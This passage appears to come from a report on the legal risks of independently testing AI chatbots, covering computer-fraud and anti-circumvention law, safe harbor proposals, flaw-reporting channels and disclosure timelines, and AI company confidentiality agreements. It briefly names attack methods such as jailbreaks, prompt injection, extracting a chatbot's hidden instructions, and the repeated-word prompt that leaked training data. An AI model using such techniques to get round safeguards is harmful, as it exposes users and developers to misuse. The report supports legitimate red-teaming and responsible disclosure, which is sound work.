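Neither part of the policy prevents a private lawsuit. The CFAA lets a company sue over damage or loss, and the Justice Department can't control who files such a case. The policy is an internal instruction that gives defendants no rights in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. It also does not bind state prosecutors. California has its own computer crime law, which also lets companies sue.

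A private plaintiff normally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the Supreme Court observed in *Van Buren* that the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A few thousand questions to a chatbot cause no such harm, but the company might try to count the wages it paid staff to investigate toward the $5,000.

### The anti-circumvention rule

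Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a model stored in a phone app could therefore violate the rule, even if they only want to test the model and never distribute a copy. A successful plaintiff can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss.

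Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone testing a chatbot on the developer's servers usually has neither.

#### The 2024 refusal

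In 2023 the Copyright Office received a petition to let researchers bypass technical locks on generative AI to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The petition later became a proposal to exempt AI "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Office supporting specific protection for AI researchers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights still recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full.

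The refusal helped researchers in one respect, because of the reasons behind it. A petitioner has to show that Section 1201 is obstructing a lawful use of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years. According to Geiger and Chopra, the Office concluded that several common methods do not amount to circumvention in the first place:

- writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, known as jailbreaks and prompt injection
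- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can make in a given time.

Section 1201 therefore did not block this research, so an exemption from it would not have helped. A researcher who gets a threatening letter about a jailbreak can now quote the Copyright Office in reply. Geiger and Chopra campaigned for this clarification and have reason to present it as a success, but they acknowledge its limits. Breaking encryption or digital rights management to study bias probably remains unlawful, because the security exemption does not cover other kinds of research.

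The Office's opinion also does not bind a judge, and companies are still testing how far Section 1201 reaches. Google sued SerpApi, which copies search results automatically, under that section. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again. Such cases matter to researchers because many collect data in the same way. Stoltz (2026) points out in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that checking facts or gauging public opinion online requires tools that can analyze far more material than a person could read. Stoltz works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes broad readings of the law.

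The Register stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the value of AI research, and that Congress could create permanent exemptions to address the underlying concerns. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these decisions, also doubts that the exemption process, which runs every three years, can do enough. It counted protection for AI researchers among the matters of "vital national importance" that participants had raised.

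#### The 2027 cycle

Petitioners could have tried again with better evidence in the current cycle, which opened in June 2026 and closed to petitions on August 24. On October 28, the Copyright Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking, which grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

There is no sign so far of a class for AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, two for video games, and repair. Gayed writes for investors and does not name the other four, so anyone who wants to support an AI exemption should check the notice for them now. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies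 are due a month later. If none of the four concerns AI research, the next chance for an exemption is the set that begins in October 2030.

The Office intends to renew the exemption for security research. It also plans to renew two exemptions for text and data mining, and confirmed that they allow researchers at nonprofit universities to bypass technical locks to assemble training data for AI. A university team may therefore have clearer permission to bypass a lock to build a model than to test someone else's model for bias.

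Even with a new exemption, Section 1201 would restrict making and distributing tools for bypassing access controls. The Librarian of Congress cannot grant exemptions from that restriction, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). One laboratory could therefore get permission to unlock a system but be unable to share its software with another laboratory that wanted to repeat the study.

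### Contracts, secrets, privacy and reputation

A company that cannot win under the CFAA may still win a claim for breach of contract. LinkedIn spent years trying to stop a data firm, hiQ Labs, from copying public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that the copying probably did not violate the CFAA, but later that year the trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Contract damages normally compensate for an actual loss, so a team running a small study risks owing little, but defending against even a weak claim can cost more than the research did.

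Trade secret claims are most likely when a tester extracts something hidden. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used crafted prompts to extract the tool's secret instructions. Researchers often extract such instructions too, because they can reveal why a chatbot behaves as it does. Federal law treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret, but it is unclear how far that protects someone who has accepted terms that forbid reverse engineering. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is in an even weaker position.

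Privacy law is a major concern if volunteers donate their chat histories, which may mention relatives, patients or colleagues who never consented, but a minor one if every "user" in the study is invented. Audits of face recognition need particular care because Illinois lets people sue private organizations that collect their face geometry without consent. University researchers should also ask their ethics board for a written decision, even if they expect it to find that the study involves no human subjects.

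A team needs to keep every prompt and every full answer from the start of a project so that it can show its statements are true if the company later sues for defamation. In most American cases, the company has to prove that a statement was false. If the court treats the company as a public figure, as seems likely for a leading AI developer, the company must also prove that the team knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The paper's wording also matters. Records can support "The chatbot recommended emergency care less often to these users," while "the company built a racist product" invites an argument about what its staff intended.

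### What companies have done to researchers and critics

#### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they had seen each one. The project, called the Ad Observatory, collected details about targeting that Facebook's public archive left out. Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut them off from its official research tools.

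Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to enforce its rules. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose advertisements were public. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then acknowledged that the order had not required it to close the accounts. Facebook never sued the researchers, and it did not need a lawsuit to close their accounts.

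#### X Corp. and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published reports of rising hate speech on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought the company. X sued CCDH in July 2023. It accused CCDH of copying posts in breach of X's terms, and of using another organization's login to reach X data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media. X said that CCDH had selected the data misleadingly to drive away advertisers, and that this had cost X tens of millions of dollars.

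Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove the reports false, and Breyer would not let it use a contract claim to recover losses from advertisers' reactions to the reports. The CFAA claim failed because the loss X claimed was money spent on investigating, and Breyer, following *Van Buren*, required technological harm.

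The ruling is the best available precedent for outside testers, but it comes from one trial court and relied partly on a California law against suits meant to suppress speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so a team planning to rely on the decision should first check the status of the appeal. CCDH also needed lawyers for months to defeat claims that the judge found meritless.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

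NBC News reported that in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Musk over its move from nonprofit control to a more conventional company structure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home during dinner. In it, OpenAI asked for Encode's private messages about a California AI safety bill as well as information about Musk.

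Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk in a court filing, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. OpenAI could legitimately ask this in a lawsuit against Musk, and Encode answered that Musk had not funded it. Kwon's explanation accounts much less well for why OpenAI asked about a state bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, said that insurers later refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

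These groups were campaigning rather than testing models, and receiving a subpoena does not mean being accused of wrongdoing. A recipient can object to an excessive request or ask a judge to cancel it. Still, a company in a lawsuit may be able to demand a research team's emails and draft findings even if it never sues the team.

### How much research the law deters

Researchers clearly worry about these risks, and federal agencies have taken their concerns seriously. There is much less evidence about how many AI studies researchers have abandoned because of them. Studies that never started leave no record, and the people who sign petitions for legal protection are not a random sample of researchers.

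The clearest cases come from social media. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, shut down its study of how Instagram ranks posts after Facebook complained. AlgorithmWatch said it feared a lawsuit it could not afford. Facebook said it had only wanted the project to comply with its terms. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have sued an academic team over good-faith testing. This may mean the danger is small, or that cautious lawyers stopped the riskiest projects early.

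New laws could add to the caution even if they don't mention researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten state bills that regulate developers of advanced AI and finds that none protects security research done with an AI model's help. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection, predicts that developers might respond by blocking anyone whose questions look like hacking, including researchers trying to fix a security flaw. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

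In 2024, few developers had promised not to take action against good-faith testers. Voluntary schemes have since tried to provide that protection, including one that the security company HackerOne launched in January 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

### Forty accounts and a medical chatbot

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot's medical advice changes with the user's stated ethnicity. The team opens 40 accounts, ten for each of four ethnic groups, and invents a patient for each account. It uses every account to ask the same 25 questions about symptoms such as chest pain, which makes 1,000 conversations.

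1. **Terms of service.** The team probably breaks rules against false registration details, and perhaps others against automation or multiple accounts. The company may close all 40 accounts at once if it notices the pattern, so the team should save each answer as it arrives.
2. **Computer fraud.** Anyone can sign up, and the team uses only what every customer can use, so the gates are up. *Sandvig* involved almost the same method. A prosecution is very unlikely, and 1,000 conversations would hardly cause $5,000 in technical harm. All of this changes if the company sends a letter telling the team to stop.
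3. **Section 1201.** Ordinary questions circumvent nothing. In the Copyright Office's view, neither would opening new accounts after a ban. But the same new accounts could put the team in the position of Power Ventures under the CFAA, so it should agree in advance that a ban or a letter halts the test until a lawyer has looked at it.
4. **Contract and trade secrets.** The company would have a fair argument that the team broke the agreement and a poor one that it lost money. The team has no need to extract hidden instructions, and leaving them alone removes most of the trade secret risk.
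5. **Privacy.** Invented patients have no privacy to lose. If the team borrowed details from hospital records to make its patients realistic, it would need the hospital's agreement and probably ethics approval.
6. **Defamation.** The paper should report how often the advice differed, how large a difference chance could produce, and which version of the chatbot the team tested. Sending the company a draft gives it an opportunity to point out errors, and shows that the authors took care.

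The team could avoid the most likely breach by stating each patient's ethnicity in the question itself and running the whole comparison through one paid API account under its own name. The app's answers can differ from the API's, so a sensible compromise is to run most of the study through the API and use a few app accounts to check that the result holds there. Using forty volunteers with real accounts would also avoid false names, but the study would then involve real people's data.

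If the legal analysis turns out to be wrong, someone has to pay any resulting costs. The person who accepts the terms of service is often a graduate student, so the team should ask the university in writing whether it will defend students and staff.

### The same test in the United Kingdom

British researchers face a stricter computer crime law. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offense to knowingly gain unauthorized access to a program or data, with a maximum sentence of two years. Access is unauthorized if the person entitled to control it has not consented. Britain has no equivalent of *Van Buren* to limit how far a company's written terms can define that consent, and the act contains no defense for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a defense for people who find and report security vulnerabilities.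 That defense might not cover a test for ethnic bias, for the same reason that such a test fits poorly into the American policy.

The rules on publication are more mixed. In England and Wales, the author has to prove that a damaging statement is true. In the United States, the company usually has to prove that it is false. But a company can sue in England and Wales only if the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, it serious financial loss. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects peer-reviewed statements in academic journals unless the author acted with malice. The 40-account team would therefore be safer in Britain if it published its findings in a journal before posting them on a blog.

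## Protecting good-faith testing with safe harbors and flaw reporting

A developer can remove much of the legal risk of outside testing by promising not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Many software companies already promise not to sue security researchers, usually in the same policy that explains how to report a flaw. The company gives up some of its power over testers and in return learns about flaws before the public does.

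### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) adapted this bargain to AI. Its 23 authors included Reid Southen, the artist who lost several Midjourney accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter with the same request.

The first of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue anyone for good-faith research that follows its published rules. The company agrees to treat the testing as authorized under computer crime law, not to bring claims for bypassing technical locks, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith.

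The technical safe harbor protects the tester's account. Under it, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and it must not restrict a project because the findings could hurt the company's interests. It also runs an access program with independent review of applications, hears appeals against suspensions, and restores the accounts of researchers it has wrongly penalized.

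In return for safe harbor, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or invade anyone's privacy. A tester who comes across other people's data must stop, report it and delete all copies.

A company can waive only its own claims, so neither promise prevents a criminal prosecution. This matters most for image and video generators, because producing some images is a crime even for a researcher trying to prove the system can do it. Longpre and colleagues ask governments to give clear guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, protection.

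#### Who decides what counts as good faith

Protection under the legal safe harbor depends on what a person did, so claiming it was research does little to help someone caught asking a chatbot for malware. Testers must be able to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they followed the rules, which will be difficult for someone who never reported a flaw. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company does not have sole discretion to decide whether a tester followed the rules.

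Account bans are harder, since a company has to respond while the suspicious requests are still arriving. The paper suggests two approaches. Universities, nonprofits or public bodies could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but publish its criteria, explain each suspension and offer an appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

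Advance approval keeps out impostors better, but a company might accept only friendly partners, and people like Southen may have no institution to vouch for them. A developer therefore needs an appeals process even if it works with universities.

### What developers promised in 2024 and what they promise now

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered research into traditional security problems, such as break-ins to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. They found evidence of an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

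The proposal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended some researchers during public-interest work. It withholds most of the details to protect those researchers, so readers cannot check whether the suspensions were unreasonable. In response to a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," although the limits of that phrase remained unclear.

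Anthropic's terms have changed less. Under its bug bounty policy published in May 2026, the company alone still decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines. The program covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or false answers, which the company asks people to email to a separate address. It is unclear whether the promise not to sue covers people who report those problems by email.

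Anthropic also pays for some jailbreak reports, but researchers must apply to join its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These terms may suit professional bug hunters, but academics who need to publish have reason to read the agreement carefully before signing.

OpenAI invites good-faith security reports on its disclosure page, requires that people share incident information "unconditionally," and puts the detailed rules on a separate bug bounty page. It also selects outside testers for a red-teaming network and commissions their work. Johnson reported that some of them may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

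The main difficulty at Google is the scope of its bounty program. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's program defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports on only three. Google sent reports of content violations elsewhere.

Security researchers therefore still get clearer terms than people who study bias or dangerous advice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes the same imbalance in public policy, where Congress encourages bug bounties and protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

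Any of these companies could also withdraw its promises. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, but keeps the old terms for vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed. This gives less protection to a team that has spent six months on a study and has not yet reported anything.

### HackerOne's standard terms

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug reporting programs for other organizations, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It came four years after a similar statement for security research.

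HackerOne's older definition, like the Justice Department's 2022 policy, covers only security flaws. HackerOne's newer *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also covers testing an AI system for an "unintended outcome," as long as the tester tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. A study of biased medical advice would fit this definition much more easily than the old one.

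A company that adopts the statement makes three promises:

- It exempts the research from terms of service that would interfere with it, on a limited basis.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them to the authorities, even if they bypassed technical protections on a system in scope.
- If someone else sues, it will make known that the research was in good faith, when the researcher asks and the company has the information.

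A researcher may lose this protection by withholding findings until the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competing product.

The statement leaves out much of the technical safe harbor. A company that exempts research from its terms has less reason to close the researcher's account, but it doesn't promise to keep the account open or to hear an appeal. The protection also applies only to research that someone reports "while this program is active," and a company could end the program halfway through a study. Because protection depends on reporting, a team that finds nothing wrong should still send a short report.

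HackerOne tells its customers not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and says they may not remove protection retroactively. If a customer and a researcher disagree, they should look to accepted best practice. This is good advice, but the safe harbor statement itself does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programs, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, so a manager at the company can't remove it on impulse. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, and a company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot out of the program. Researchers should therefore check both the badge and the list of covered systems.

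It is hard to tell how much difference the framework has made. HackerOne's launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy on HackerOne's site. This suggests but does not confirm that Anthropic had not adopted the framework. OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through Bugcrowd, a competing service.

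### Writing the protection into law

A statute could protect testers from developers that promise nothing, and from those that change their minds. Brundage and colleagues support one for both researchers and professional auditors, since a small audit group might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit it could not afford. They would attach conditions:

- The tester works under disclosed rules and follows responsible disclosure practices.
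- The tester does not take or misuse sensitive information, or do anything that would be illegal on other grounds.
- The protection covers both lawsuits and the loss of an account.
- In a dispute, the tester has to show that they met the conditions.

They also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a medical chatbot and patients follow its dangerous advice. If the law protects the auditor, and the developer escapes liability by pointing to the audit, the patients have nobody to sue. A legislature could avoid this by protecting auditors only from the developer's claims over the testing, so that injured people could still sue.

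A U.S. Senate bill would help people report AI flaws, but its reporting and testing provisions would not protect them from lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would accept voluntary reports of AI incidents from researchers and civil society groups and publish a database of the incidents. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Qualified independent experts could also test unreleased advanced models at a facility run by the National Security Agency, which could limit what they publish to protect classified or proprietary information.

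Two other bills protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to committee in May 2026. The RISE Act in the U.S. Senate uses "safe harbor" to mean a developer's immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, relies on its product. The term "AI safe harbor" alone therefore doesn't show whom a bill protects.

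Legislatures have done more to protect researchers in neighboring fields. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators reintroduced in 2023 but Congress did not pass, would have protected some researchers who collect data from social media. Belgium has protected good-faith security researchers by law since 2023, if they report quickly, do no more than necessary and get the national cybersecurity center's consent before publishing. Like the defense Britain is considering, the Belgian law might not cover a test for bias.

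### A sound clause and three difficult testers

Developers can protect testers without waiting for a statute. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can offer much the same protection by contract if it publishes explicit permission to test and a promise not to retaliate. A sound clause would cover the following points.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Covered people | Anyone, with or without an institution, including people who report under a pseudonym |
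| Covered conduct | Testing for any flaw, including bias, dangerous output and ways around safeguards, and publishing the results |
| Limits | No harm to other users, no keeping of their data, no demand for payment in exchange for a report, and no use of the answers to build a competing product |
| Reporting duty | Prompt notice to the developer; publication after 90 days if attackers could use the flaw, or after 14 days if they could not |
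| Developer's promise | No lawsuit, no report to the police and no lasting account ban |
| Decision-maker | An independent reviewer whom neither side can dismiss during a dispute |
| Appeal | Reasons for a suspension within five working days and a decision within twenty |
| Duration | Protection for all testing that began while the clause was in force |

The clause also needs to say who bears the burden of proof. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that a company take no legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules. Brundage and colleagues would instead ask the tester to demonstrate compliance. A company's own promise should follow the first approach, since the company wrote the rules and holds the server logs. The second makes more sense in a statute that overrides the company's objections. Under either approach,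 minor slips shouldn't end the protection. GitHub, the software hosting company, promises not to take action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy.

Limits from security research need some adjustment for AI. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a vulnerability beyond the minimum needed to prove it exists. Opening a locked database once is enough to prove a flaw, but a chatbot may give a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, so the tester has to repeat the question hundreds of times to measure that rate. The clause should allow as many attempts as are needed for a reliable estimate and require the tester to store any dangerous output securely.

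**The careful academic.** The university team with 40 invented patients should have little trouble, because the clause waives the rule against false registration details and biased medical advice counts as a flaw. If an automated system closes the accounts, the team sends its study plan to the company and, if that fails, to the reviewer. The team can publish after 14 days because attackers gain nothing from learning that a chatbot gives some ethnic groups worse advice.

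Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write functioning malware and posts it anonymously on social media the same evening. The safe harbor clause protects the testing but not the post, because the developer had no time to respond. Anonymity doesn't change this, since the tester could have reported the flaw under a pseudonym, kept the case number as proof and published after 90 days. Losing the safe harbor doesn't make the post illegal, and the company would still need a valid legal claim to sue over it.

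The safe harbor clause does not protect a rival company that collects two million answers, trains its own model on them and describes the project as a robustness test. It should protect a rival's safety staff who find a flaw, report it and delete the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025, and the public would lose useful information if a clause excluded everyone who works for a competitor. The reviewer can distinguish the two cases by asking how many answers the company collected, what it did with them and when it reported the flaw. If a company both ran a safety test and trained its own model on the answers, the safe harbor should cover only the safety test.

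### Reporting a flaw

A safe harbor is of limited use if researchers cannot tell where to send their findings. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West", with some people posting their methods for breaking safeguards on social media. Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard process for reporting flaws in the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

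#### What to put in the report

Longpre and Appel summarize the contents of the proposed AI Flaw Report:

- the system that the researcher tested, and when
- what happened, and how the company can reproduce it
- which of the company's policies the behavior violates
- tags that help the company decide how urgent the problem is
- for a bad answer, how often it appears in response to relevant prompts.

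A flaw report usually needs more than the model's name, since the same model can answer differently in an app and through an API. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, during the work on FLARE-AI, that they need the version, how the tester accessed it, and the tester's location, which can determine which laws apply. The report should also state whether the flaw is already public. Recipients consider this critical for setting priorities, but only 2 of the 12 systems in the survey included a question about it.

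Child sexual abuse material is an exception to all of this, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. A tester who encounters it should stop, attach nothing to the report and contact the appropriate authority, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave people filing reports guidance on this material.

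#### Where to send it

A method that breaks one chatbot often breaks others, but a developer that learns of it has little commercial reason to warn its rivals. A researcher who finds such a method usually has to tell each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organizations can take a day or more. The FLARE-AI survey found that the channels differ in what they accept and how much information they ask for.

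| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty program | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6–9 |
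| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 7 |

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and companies handle software vulnerabilities that affect several products. Longpre and Appel want a similar Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. It would send each report to all affected developers, the companies that build on their models and the relevant agencies, and would set a date for publication. The center would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

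FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, tries to provide some of these benefits without storing reports centrally. A researcher fills in one form with as few as six required answers, downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. When the tool launched as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations, so for now researchers will probably have to send most copies themselves.

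#### How long to wait

The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw comes from software security, and at least one well-known AI case has followed it. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

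Publishing a flaw can help attackers, particularly when the same method works on several companies' models and only one has fixed it. But attackers may already know the method, and secrecy keeps it from the people at risk and reduces the pressure on the company to fix it. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that software vendors released patches faster once a vulnerability became public. A fixed delay before publication gives the company time to fix the flaw without letting it postpone publication forever. If the flaw still works when the delay ends, the researcher can publish how often it occurs and whom it affects, and leave out the exact prompt.

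Some companies tie the date for publishing a flaw to their own progress in fixing it. IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is publicly available, which protects customers who need time to install it. But a researcher who follows this recommendation may never publish if the company never fixes the flaw, and retraining a model is often slower and less certain than patching a program. Ninety days from the first report is a better default for AI, and the wait should be shorter if people are already getting hurt.

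#### When a company does not answer

Researchers should try a second channel before assuming that a company is ignoring them, since developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of reports. After two weeks of silence, researchers can reasonably ask the CERT Coordination Center for help with a security flaw. The center normally waits 45 days before publishing, so a researcher who has promised the companies 90 days needs to tell the center at the start.

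Anthropic's policy asks researchers not to tell any third party or the public about a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company. Read literally, this means a researcher who never gets a reply can't approach a coordinator or publish without putting the safe harbor at risk. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, and never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' products. It could solve the rest of the problem by adding that 90 days without a reply counts as confirmation.

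#### A sample timeline

Suppose a team finds a form of words that makes three companies' chatbots recommend dangerous combinations of medicines.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 12 | The team reports the flaw to all three companies on the same day and proposes to publish on April 12, 90 days later. It saves proof of each report. |
| January 15 | Company A confirms receipt. Company B replies that harmful answers are outside its bounty program, so the team resends the report to B's safety address. Company C does not answer. |
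| January 26 | The team tries another address at C and asks the CERT Coordination Center for help, explaining the April date. The center may decline if it doesn't regard the flaw as a security vulnerability. |
| March 15 | The team repeats its test. A has fixed the flaw and B has partly fixed it. The team sends all three companies a draft of its paper and asks for factual corrections. |
| March 29 | B asks for more time and gives a date for its repair. The team agrees to a single extension of 14 days and tells A and C. |
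| April 26 | The team publishes the failure rates, the dates of its reports and each company's response. It leaves out the exact wording because the flaw still works on C's chatbot. |
| July 26 | The team tests all three chatbots again and publishes the new results. |

The extension applies to all three companies because a paper about A's chatbot would show attackers where to look in B's. The team allows only one extension so that the slowest company cannot decide when the public finds out. By April, C has had 104 days to respond, and its customers need to know that its chatbot still gives dangerous advice about their medicines.

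## What keeps AI company employees from speaking

A safe harbor can protect outsiders who test a product for faults, but it does little for an employee who learns of one at work. The employee has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, often holds shares in the company, and may need its sponsorship to stay in the country. Each gives the company some power over what the employee says, often without a threat.

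### Contracts, shares and visas

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal nonpublic information, which includes much more than trade secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that it also covers internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. An employee who tells a reporter that the company skipped a safety test may therefore break the agreement without revealing anything useful to competitors.

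A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is accurate and reveals no secrets. It is most powerful when the company ties it to equity, the shares or similar interests that make up much of an AI researcher's pay. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. If a company can cancel vested equity, people who speak out can lose pay they have already earned. A private company can also pressure former employees by deciding who may sell shares and when.

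Many employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, in which the employee agrees in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is closed, and the decision usually stays private. If a company dismisses three people for raising the same danger, each may never learn about the other two, and journalists have no court file to read. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe these clauses in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* as a way for companies to keep disputes out of view.

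Foreign staff on an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for specialists, need an employer to sponsor them. If the job ends, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. This risk can keep employees from speaking even if no manager mentions the visa, so it is hard to tell how many people it has silenced.

Fear of hurting their careers can keep employees quiet even when no contract forbids them to speak. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and their employees often know one another. A hiring manager can turn down a known critic without giving a reason. Safety specialists who want to study unreleased models have especially few other places to work.

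### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a 2024 review of departures from the company, the equity made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

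Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms the following month. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the agreement. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed without reading them closely, but the documents make his explanation harder to accept.

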